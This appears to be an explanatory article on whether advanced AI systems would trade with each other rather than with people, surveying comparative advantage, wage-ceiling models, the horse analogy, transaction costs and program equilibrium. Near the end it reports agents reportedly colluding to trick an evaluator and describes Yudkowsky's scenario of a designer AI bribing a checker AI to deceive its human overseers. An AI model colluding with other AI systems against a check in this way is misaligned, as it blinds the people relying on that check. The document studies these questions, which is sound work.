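# Would AI systems trade with each other rather than with people, and what would that mean for human welfare?

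## What would it mean for AI systems to trade with each other instead of with people?

Most adults sell their work, or the use of something they own, to pay for food, housing and everything else. This works only while somebody wants to buy what they sell. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have begun to ask what would happen if the most productive parties in the economy were AI systems, and if those systems could get what they use (electricity, chips, designs, repairs) from other AI systems on better terms than any person could offer. People might then have little left to sell. Whether that will happen and whether it would make people worse off are separate questions, but both depend on whose goals the trading serves.

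### Agents with principals, and AI systems with their own goals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person, firm or system whose goals its trades serve. For example, someone who tells an agent to find a used bicycle for under $100 is the agent's principal. If the seller also uses an agent, the two agents do all the haggling, but one person still ends up with the bicycle and another with the money.

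AI agents already trade with each other on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment among the AI company's own staff, agents built on its Claude models represented 69 employees in a week-long market for second-hand goods. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without employees approving anything during the bargaining. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to work as personal shoppers that compare prices and make purchases. They argue that an agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing because nobody can write down all of their own preferences. Such mistakes harm the person the agent represents but do not shut that person out of the economy.

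The other case is an AI system that trades for goals of its own. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) counts a system as having goals if it reliably acts as though it were after something, whether or not it has feelings or wishes. Those goals may differ from the ones its developers had in mind. Hadfield and Koh explain that developers train many systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, and that rewards, like a contract, cannot cover every situation in advance. The developer ends up with a system that pursues some goal well, but can't be sure what that goal is.

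*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) gives the deliberately odd example of an AI system whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible, in a country whose law lets it own property. It could buy paperclips or set up a factory, much as a company would. It would need steel, electricity and compute, meaning the chips and running time that AI systems need to work. If other AI systems sold it all of these and spent their earnings on projects equally unrelated to human wants, no person would be involved anywhere in the chain as a worker or customer.

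Nothing on that scale exists. The nearest example in *Project Deal* was a joke, in which an employee told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5. It picked 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in the office on its behalf. Even then, a person had set the budget and given the order. The law could make the second case a serious possibility, though. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways of holding agents to account. One is to register every agent to a person or firm that is responsible for what it does, so that every trade has a principal behind it. The other is to treat the agent like a corporation, as a legal person with its own assets.

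The worry about people losing their place in trade mainly concerns AI systems with their own goals. In a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can perfectly tell them from ordinary ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all production goes into more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on a strong assumption about how hard mutants are to detect, and better inspection of the machines would undermine it. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) treats people and AI agents alike as traders acting for their own benefit, and finds some equilibria (patterns of trade that no party has reason to leave) in which the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable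 ones. Its model does not yet cover agents under someone else's control, such as personal shoppers.

Agents that act for people can raise the same worry if they act for very few people. Suppose that a few thousand people own nearly all AI systems, along with the mines, farms and power stations that those systems run, and their agents buy from one another. Every deal serves a human being, but everyone else has about as little to offer as if the AI systems were trading for themselves. Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, everyone else has to bargain with the people who control it instead of with the AI itself, and what matters is how much those people care about the rest. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey of the field, also separates the danger that automation transfers wealth and power to the owners of AI from the danger that AI does harm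 its owners never intended. The two could feel identical to someone without an income, but the remedies differ, because a government can tax a few thousand owners but can tax an AI system with its own goals only if it can still make that system obey the law.

The number of deals between machines is therefore a poor measure of the problem. An economy in which agents make every purchase could serve people very well, provided that most people have agents acting for them and money to spend.

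### Why a stronger party would trade with a weaker one

Economists have a standard argument that a system which does everything better than people can still have a use for them. The argument, which a May 2026 Econlib article traces to David Ricardo's 1817 work, rests on what each party gives up when it takes on a job. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 designs or 50 meals, while a person can make 1 design or 2 meals.

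| | Designs in an hour | Meals in an hour | What one meal costs | What one design costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 designs | half a meal |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a design | 2 meals |

The AI system has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can make more of each than the person can with the same time or resources. It makes 100 times as many designs and 25 times as many meals.

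But the AI system cannot spend the same minute on both meals and designs. In an hour it can make either 50 meals or 100 designs, so it gives up two designs for each meal. What a party gives up making when it makes something else is called its opportunity cost. The person gives up one design to cook two meals, or half a design per meal. The person's opportunity cost for a meal is therefore a quarter of the AI system's, even though the person cooks far more slowly. Having the lower opportunity cost gives the person a comparative advantage in meals, which a party can have even if the other is better at making everything. The AI system has the comparative advantage in designs, since it gives up half a meal for each design and the person gives up two.

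If they trade one design for each meal, the AI system gets a meal for one design instead of the two it would have forgone by cooking, so it gains one design. The person could have made half a design in the time it took to cook that meal, so they gain half a design. Someone who cooks for an hour and sells both meals gets two designs, instead of the one they could have made in that hour.

Together the two parties are better off by one and a half designs for every meal traded. These gains from trade are what the parties get from exchange beyond what each could get without it, and neither party's gain is the other's loss. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* calls it a common mistake to picture trade as a swap of objects with fixed values, when its point is to create value by matching what one party needs with what the other can do.

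The arithmetic is correct, and both sides would gain from trading at any rate between half a design and two designs per meal. Applying it to a real economy raises four questions.

- Can the AI system get its meals from another AI system, and at what price?
- Is the transaction cost (the cost of finding a partner, communicating, agreeing and checking that both sides keep the deal) smaller than what the AI system saves, which in this example is 36 seconds of its time per meal?
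- Where between half a design and two designs does the price settle, and so who gets most of the gain?
- Can each side refuse and count on the other to leave it alone, as the theorem assumes, according to a commenter on Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025)?

Bargaining theory measures each side's gain from a deal against its disagreement point, which is what that side ends up with if bargaining fails. A person who turns down an AI system's offer and must then bid against it for land and electricity could end up with very little.

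The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the other did not exist. For people, this is their position before AI. Mohseni stresses that the disagreement point can lie below this baseline, so people might rightly accept a peaceful bargain and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

### Will trade with people last?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could still earn a good living even if AI becomes better than them at every task. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, reasons that compute will always be finite, so its owners will put it to its most valuable uses and leave other work to people. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith replied to the many readers who had taken this for a promise. He said that he had only called the outcome possible, and that it depends on limits that constrain AI but not people. Compute is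 such a limit, but energy is not, because people need it too. If AI could turn ever more energy into ever more compute, the market might direct energy to data centres and leave people to starve. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, so his argument does not cover AI systems that trade for goals of their own.

Barnett expects human labour to matter less and less to the economy, but he does not expect this to lead to disaster. He argues that as people lose influence they become easier to harm, but there is also less reason to harm them. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone's plans and whom few people have a motive to fight. He thinks that even in a less than ideal future, people could have something like a comfortable retirement. Steven Byrnes disagreed, replying that AI systems that care nothing for people could agree among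 themselves to take what people own, and that any deal they offered to avoid a fight would get worse as people had less to bargain with.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects a bad outcome for humanity. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that a seller gets paid only if the buyer cannot get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere, and that Ricardo's law does not show that trading with people is always more profitable than taking their land. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a vastly superhuman AI would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky replies that a billionaire could also easily spare $77, but does not give it to a stranger for that reason alone.

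Part of this argument holds even without a catastrophe. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an introductory post on the same dispute, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns for it. Human pay could fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive, even while the principle still held.

In Mohseni's view, the outcome ultimately depends on the AI's goals. People can benefit from an indifferent AI as long as they have leverage, the power to withhold something it needs or to harm its interests. The power to withhold shrinks as the AI becomes more independent, meaning that it could produce a larger fraction of its full output without anything people supply. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage will fade as AI becomes more capable, which is the premise that someone who agrees with Smith would contest.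 If both do fade, people will stay as well off as they were before AI only through alignment, the degree to which an AI system's own goals include what is good for people.

Mohseni grants Barnett that an AI that could get everything it wanted without touching anything people have would leave them no worse off, even if it never traded with them. But people can lose without a war if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials, an exception Smith also makes. An AI whose goals can always absorb more resources would have a reason to bid for them, while one with modest goals might not.

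## If AI systems are better at every task, why would anyone still hire people?

The economic case for people keeping their jobs is that AI systems will be busy with more valuable work. Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a block of compute can run an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The same compute could instead run an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000 of value, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor gives up far less, since nothing else she could do with the hour is worth much. So the AI does the engineering and the patient sees the human, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

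The argument depends on compute being scarce, and some readers objected that compute would one day be too cheap to ration. Smith replied that more AI also means more wealth, that people will find things to spend it on, and that their spending will raise the value of AI's best uses. If income reached $10 million per person, he thinks, rich people would hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Pay has risen through past automation too. After inflation, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974.

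Smith makes an exception for energy, whose price AI's owners could bid up beyond what people can afford. As a milder precedent, he cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. But he doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making compute expensive. If energy does become the main limit, he expects governments to cap or tax AI's use of resources before people starve.

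Steve Newman, a blogger who writes about AI, objected in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that this last step replaces an economic argument with a political one. He and Smith then exchanged emails in March 2024, which Newman published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why someone who cared only about growth would spend anything on feeding and housing people instead of building more chip factories. Smith agreed that many people could end up poor unless one of three things was true: nature limits how much AI anyone can build, governments limit the energy that goes to data centres, or people share in the ownership of resources. He added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind. They disagree mainly about whether the natural limit exists, and Newman doesn't expect a serious one.

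### The most anyone would pay a person

Smith's example has only one block of compute, which is worth more in engineering than in medicine. Suppose AI companies keep adding compute until AI systems do all the engineering worth $2,000 a block, and the next block rents for $500. A patient can then buy $1,000 worth of care for $500. A human doctor who provides a fifth as much care can charge at most $100 for it.

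The same reasoning puts a ceiling on any wage. Nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to rent the AI time that does the same work:

highest hourly wage = person's output × (rent of an AI hour ÷ AI's output)

In the previous section's example, an AI system could cook 50 meals in an hour and a person could cook two. If an hour of the AI's time rents for $100, each meal it cooks costs $2, so the person can earn at most $4 an hour from cooking. If the rent falls to $1, each meal costs 2 cents and the person can earn at most 4 cents an hour.

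A falling money wage is not enough to make anyone poor. Here the price of a meal has fallen just as far as the wage, so in both cases an hour of cooking buys two meals, exactly what the person could have made without trading. The person can also get more designs than before. The AI system makes 100 designs an hour, so a design costs $1 at the higher rent, and the $4 from an hour of cooking buys four designs, compared with the one the person could have made alone in that time. When AI systems sell both goods at cost, a meal trades for two designs, which is the best rate for the person in the range worked out in the previous section.

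People do become poor if something they need and can't make gets more expensive relative to AI time. Suppose every meal also needs ingredients, which take land and energy to grow. An employer has to buy the ingredients no matter who cooks, so the cook can still charge only for the cooking.

| Rent of an AI hour | Most a person can earn in an hour | Meals this buys if ingredients are free | Meals this buys if ingredients cost $1 a meal |
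|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| $1 | 4 cents | 2 | 0.04 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, a person has to work for more than 25 hours to buy one meal, even though they cook as fast as before and still have a comparative advantage in cooking. If the price of the ingredients had fallen to 1 cent along with everything else, an hour's work would still buy 1.3 meals. How much a person's work can buy depends on whether demand from AI's owners keeps the land and energy needed to produce food expensive.

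The formula also assumes that several hours of worse work can replace one hour of better work, which is roughly true of meals but not of surgery. In the doctor example, a patient who needs only one appointment gains $500 by renting the AI doctor, but would gain only $200 from the human doctor even if the human doctor worked for free. Newman makes the same point about delivery vans, which few companies would let a human drive once AI drives much more safely. For work like this, the ceiling can drop to zero while compute is still expensive.

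### What happens when AI does all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what this ceiling would mean for an entire economy. He assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing and that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the know-how to turn compute into every kind of work that people do. Some kinds of work would take far more compute than others. Matching a good therapist, for example, might take an enormous but finite amount to make up for the missing human touch.

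Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people or advancing science, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

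In this model, AI systems eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's example never required both sides to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. Suppose that AI systems start out specialising in designs and people in meals, that both are bottlenecks, and that compute keeps doubling. The economy would produce more and more designs but no more meals. Meals would become more valuable relative to designs, until some of the AI systems could produce more value by cooking. From then on, a human cook is worth only the AI time that she frees for something else.

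If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output ends up as

output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all human workers)

where A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. A worker earns A times the compute that it would take to replace them. Doubling the amount of compute nearly doubles output but leaves the wage where it was, so the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at the higher brain estimate, eight billion people would supply about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total.

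People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but it pays less than the wage ceiling. So many people are available for these jobs that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

Smith and Restrepo therefore agree that people could still find work but disagree about what happens to their pay. Smith expects the opportunity cost of AI to rise without limit as the world gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level above zero, and so do wages. Pay could keep rising if AI also does scientific research, because each unit of compute and the worker it could replace would then become more productive over time, but labour's share of income would still vanish.

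Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot reduce the total wages of workers as a group. If a small group of people moved to a zone without AGI and worked as everyone did before, they would produce what they used to produce. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive market already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so they must already earn at least that much. This argument fails if production also needs land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to bid against the AGI economy for those resources. Restrepo shows that the total of wages and income from land would still not fall, but workers who own no land, such as tenant farmers, could still lose income.

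All of this assumes that there is always useful work for compute to do. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, models what happens if that work runs out. In his model, someone must first turn a messy need into a clear task by specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose AI produces 90 cents of value per task on average and setting up a task costs 20 cents. Firms will keep setting up tasks until all the compute is busy, and AI's time on each task is worth the remaining 70 cents. If setting up a task costs 90 cents or more, nobody creates new ones. Once there is more compute than the existing tasks can use, some of it sits idle and the rent on compute falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and the income goes to whoever owns the tasks.

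Employers would stop hiring people only if AI could work without them. If every task still needs a person to use judgement or take responsibility, people become the scarce input and all the income goes to them. Garicano gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but in 2025 demand and pay for them were at record highs, because liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved in each one.

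### Wages could rise for years and then collapse

Restrepo mostly describes the economy's long-run outcome. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the transition and find that workers can infer little from rising pay about what comes next.

In their model, machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, and the economy needs some of every task. Early on, automation raises wages, because machines produce plenty of whatever they can do and this makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until there are too many workers for the tasks that are left. Some have to go back to tasks that machines also do, and from then on everyone earns only what a comparable machine earns. If the economy has ten times as much capital (machines and other equipment) as labour, this point comes when machines can do ten-elevenths of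 all tasks. In one example, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh also simulate how quickly this might happen. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, machines can soon do most tasks but never the hardest ones. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built so many machines that workers are scarce again. Smith read these results as partly supporting his argument, since wages fall a long way but not to zero.

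With the numbers Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5 after the collapse, a little over a third of its starting level. People in the model would also earn 0.5 if they did every task without machines. Restrepo's reassurance uses a similar comparison, because computers do none of the work in his pre-AGI economy. Neither model rules out a large fall from today's wages.

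Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. Korinek and Suh first add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of national income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines, even though there are always some tasks only people can do. If the model instead includes AI that automates research, wages eventually rise faster and faster, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but do not combine them in one model, so their work doesn't show which would be stronger.

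### Could wages fall below what a person needs to live?

Matthew Barnett expects scarce resources to eventually push human wages below subsistence level. In an early 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, he guessed that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>

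L is labour, K is capital, W is land, and A (not the same quantity as Restrepo's A) is the level of technology. The exponents add to one, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. If AGI can replace any worker, running more of it has the same effect as adding workers. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which shrinks when labour grows faster than everything else.

In the near term, wages could fall because AI may multiply faster than the equipment it works with. The world's compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. By Barnett's equation, wages would fall by about 94% if labour receives 60% of income and AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand while everything else stays the same. He thinks this is plausible but far from certain, because AI could also speed up construction and research.

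In the long run, the squeeze on wages is much weaker because people and AI can build more equipment, though they cannot make more land. If land receives 10% of income, multiplying both labour and capital by a thousand only halves the wage, and doubling the level of technology would cancel the loss. Barnett's long-run pessimism therefore depends on technology eventually reaching a limit. He argues that it must, because productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That rules out endless growth, but it does not show that growth will slow within a century. His odds are a personal judgement, since the dates cannot be derived from the equation.

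Barnett also explains why wages would not stop falling at subsistence level. In a purely human economy, if wages drop below what people need to live, some workers die and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages up again. AI systems could keep working and multiplying at a wage that covers only their electricity, which might cost far less than feeding a person. He stresses that he is not predicting mass starvation, since people could also live on dividends, government support or charity.

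### Are people like horses?

Horses are the usual example of workers replaced by machines. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to the economist Brian Albrecht in *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960 it was 85% below its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Horses were as strong and fast as before, but an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care, according to a World Economic Forum article (2015). The article raises the question of what would happen to people without property if the same became true of them. Smith points out that food was getting cheaper at the time. Horses instead lost the competition for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them.

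*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. One is that people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. (A later section covers income from assets.) Another is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Food prices have fallen sharply, yet farmers still earn a good living because a tractor lets each of them grow so much more.

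Tabarrok's remaining reason is that AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, but AI's advantage over people may vary by task. It might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. When its advantage varies this much, adding more AI raises what people can produce, because each person can free an AI system for whatever it does best. Tabarrok admits this does not guarantee higher pay, since the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises.

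The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap AI for workers. A value of 2 means that when AI gets 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 2% more AI per worker. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages if the elasticity is below about 3 and reduces the labour share if it is above 1, so between those values workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. Tabarrok notes that the elasticity between workers with and without a degree is just under 2. He reasons that AI should be even harder to substitute for workers, because AI and people differ more than two groups of people do.

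This is a good reason to expect rising wages while AI still needs people for part of the work, but a much weaker one once AI can do everything. In the meal example, the AI system is 100 times better at designs and only 25 times better at meals, which makes it an imperfect substitute in Tabarrok's sense. Because of that difference, an hour of cooking buys four designs instead of one, but the cook's wage still has a ceiling. AI's advantage also varies between tasks in Restrepo's model, and wages there still can't exceed the cost of replacing the worker with AI. A commenter on *What about the horses* gives an example. A human body needs roughly 100 watts. Suppose an AI system needs only 10 watts to build and run and is twice as good as the best economist. Then that economist's work is worth at most 5 watts, however much better the AI is at programming.

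The history of horses also shows why a measurement made today may not hold in the future. Early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. But tractors kept improving, and by 1950 the horse population was 70% below its peak.

Tabarrok names two developments that would undermine his case. One is robots with roughly human intelligence that take many jobs without speeding up technology or making society much richer. The other is a world where people spend most of their time and money in virtual reality, on status goods that only AI can make.

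### If people spend the savings on other people

Albrecht thinks the comparison with horses overlooks what customers do with the money that automation saves them. Demand for human work would disappear only if none of the money people spend went to workers at any stage, from the farm to the cleaning of the shop. So far, as goods have become cheaper, Americans have moved much of the money they saved to services such as healthcare and education, where more of each dollar goes to workers. The American industries that buy the most software pay workers 67% of the value they add, compared with 55% in those that buy the least.

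Albrecht then considers an extreme case in which 85% of spending goes to things made entirely by AI. The other 15% goes to things like elder care and live performance, where at least 30% of the price pays for human labour. Workers would still get at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. If they get about 60% today, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold for their total pay to return to its current level. That is possible with very fast growth, but the 15% and the 30% are his assumptions, and nothing in the calculation prevents them from shrinking.

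Philip Trammell thinks employers will probably still hire people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) begins with the best case for human work. In its example, machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human performances at most one. Once everyone has a warehouse full of machine-made goods, doubling them adds almost nothing, so people could end up spending nearly all of their money on performances. Trammell argues that this is unlikely in practice because land and natural beaches will be scarce too, and because rich people may spend without limit on longer lives or philanthropy, and governments on weapons.

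He still thinks that wages might rise even as labour's share of income falls to almost nothing. Italians, for example, collect only a small part of the world's income, but they earn more than they would if they were the only people in it. He also describes how wages could reach zero even with no shortage of land or energy. Watching a concert or riding with a human driver takes time that the customer could spend on something better that AI provides. Customers might therefore refuse human services even for free, just as few people today would accept a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse.

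Albrecht replies that AI would have to win customers away from every kind of human work at once. His evidence is that people have consistently wanted more services involving other people as they have grown richer. But this evidence is only about human customers. The paperclip-making AI system from the previous section has no use for a concert or a carer, and would spend any savings on more steel from other AI systems.

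## Would AI systems find each other easier to deal with than people?

A trade that looks good for both sides may still not happen if arranging it costs more than it saves. In the meal example, the AI system saves 36 seconds of its time by buying a meal from a person for one design. If an hour of its time rents for $4, that saving is worth 4 cents. If finding a cook, explaining the order and checking the food costs the AI system 5 cents, it would lose a cent by trading, so it would cook the meal itself, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking.

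The person could keep the deal by charging less. At half a design per meal, the lowest price the person would accept, the AI system saves 6 cents and comes out a cent ahead. But the person is then no better off than working alone. Transaction costs therefore reduce people's pay before ending the trade altogether.

They can also buy from another AI system. At the original price, the person's meal costs 9 cents in total, 4 cents for the meal and 5 cents to arrange it. Another AI system that sells meals at its cooking cost of 8 cents is cheaper, as long as dealing with it costs less than a cent.

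Faster AI could make this worse. If the AI system became a thousand times faster at both cooking and designing, its opportunity costs would stay the same, and it would still gain one design per meal by trading. But spending 45 seconds arranging the deal would now mean giving up 1,250 designs instead of one and a quarter, assuming it does nothing else in that time. If it could send a message and do other work until the person replied, it would lose only the compute needed to write the message and read the answer.

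Newman raises a similar objection in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. For many jobs, he expects AI to finish the work before he could explain to a person what he wanted. One of his readers replied with Smith's point that AI would be busy with more valuable work. That answer is reasonable when the customer is a person, who spends their own time explaining, but it is weaker when the customer is an AI system, because the more valuable its time is, the more it loses by explaining things to people.

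### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do useful work that people can't force them to do. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, drive other insects off crops, or carry glue into small cracks. Grace is responding to a common objection to the idea that advanced AI might trade with people, which is that people don't trade with ants. Those who make this objection assume that ants have nothing people want, and that people could simply take it if they did.

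Ants would also be cheap compared with a human cleaner, who costs about $35 an hour. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could carry off 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

Grace thinks people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or offer to pay for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. AI systems can talk to people, and people can keep agreements, so the comparison of people to ants fails in this form. Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, and getting that agreement might take an AI system fewer resources than removing them.

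One reply is that ants lack understanding as well as language. To clean a pipe on request, they would have to understand an unfamiliar job and recognise when they had finished it. People might be just as lost if an AI system tried to explain its work to them. Grace answers that two parties need very few shared ideas to trade, since even a warning to leave a house in return for a plate of honey would be a useful deal with ants. But this only shows that simple deals would still be possible, and those may not be worth much.

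Humanity also can't sign an agreement as a single party. If an AI system offered a town money to move, and one resident in a hundred took the offer as an insult and sabotaged the system's equipment, the system would have to pay for guards as well. The guards might cost more than it gained from dealing with the other 99.

Grace concedes that people could eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

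### What AI systems could offer each other

AI systems may have several advantages over people as trading partners for one another. The simplest is speed, since two systems can exchange long documents and act on them in seconds.

Many AI systems may be copies of the same model. Two copies with the same goal have little reason to cheat each other. But copies can work for different principals, as they did in *Project Deal*, where agents built on Claude models haggled with each other on behalf of different employees.

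There is some evidence that AI agents will make sacrifices for one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In these incidents, agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

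AI systems might be able to read each other's code before deciding what to do, which is the advantage theorists have studied most. Hadfield and Koh think this would let AI systems make commitments that people cannot. The theory starts from a situation in which neither side can trust the other.

### How two programs can keep a bargain

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows why even a simple swap can fail. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without knowing what the other will do. They will never meet again, and nobody will punish a cheat. Suppose both caps are worth 3 points, only the preferred cap is worth 2, only the original cap is worth 1, and no cap is worth 0.

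| | Rose hands over her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bill hands over his cap | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| Bill keeps his cap | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

Whatever Rose does, Bill gets one more point by keeping his cap, and the same is true for Rose. They both keep their caps and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2. Economists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

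Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having the players submit computer programs that can read each other. For Bill and Rose, it would work like this:

1. Each of them submits a program that hands over the cap if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps it.
2. Each program compares the two texts. They match, so both programs hand over the caps, and Bill and Rose get 2 points each.
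3. Suppose Rose had submitted a program that always keeps the cap. The texts would differ, so Bill's program would keep his cap too, and Rose would get 1 point instead of 2.
4. Any other change to Rose's program would also make Bill's program keep his cap, so she could never get more than 1 point by changing it.

Bill is in the same position, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs like this is called a program equilibrium. It works because each player commits to a program before the other program decides, so neither player can promise one thing and do another.

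The result shows that cooperation is possible but not that it will happen. Duclaux and colleagues point out that two programs that always keep their caps are also in equilibrium. AI systems could also use the same method to lock in a very one-sided deal. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could get if all the others tried to leave them with as little as possible.

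Matching texts exactly is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, would make the other program refuse. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce a match. A program could instead simulate the other one to see what it does, but if both did this, they might simulate each other forever.

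*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) solves this with programs that prove things about each other. In a version that Duclaux and colleagues describe, each program hands over its cap only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other will do the same. This seems circular, since each program's decision appears to depend on the other's.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets around the problem. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs will hand over their caps. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and hand over its cap, which would make the statement true. So by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and two programs that search long enough will find it and trade. They can do this even if their code is completely different, and neither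 will ever hand over its cap to a program that keeps its own.

### Could a person take part?

People can't take part directly, because nobody can print out a person's mind for an AI system to read. Nor could a person reliably predict what a far more capable system will do by reading its code. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any person, that all have different goals. He thinks the obvious outcome is that they cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

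Yudkowsky also claims that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent. Suppose people ask one AI system to design molecular machines and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker could verify this commitment, both would gain by deceiving the people who relied on the check. AI systems that could make such deals could also agree with each other to pay human sellers low prices.

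But people can also play Tennenholtz's game. He describes programs that act for users, as automatic bidders do on eBay. Someone who can't read code could have an AI agent write their program and read the other side's.

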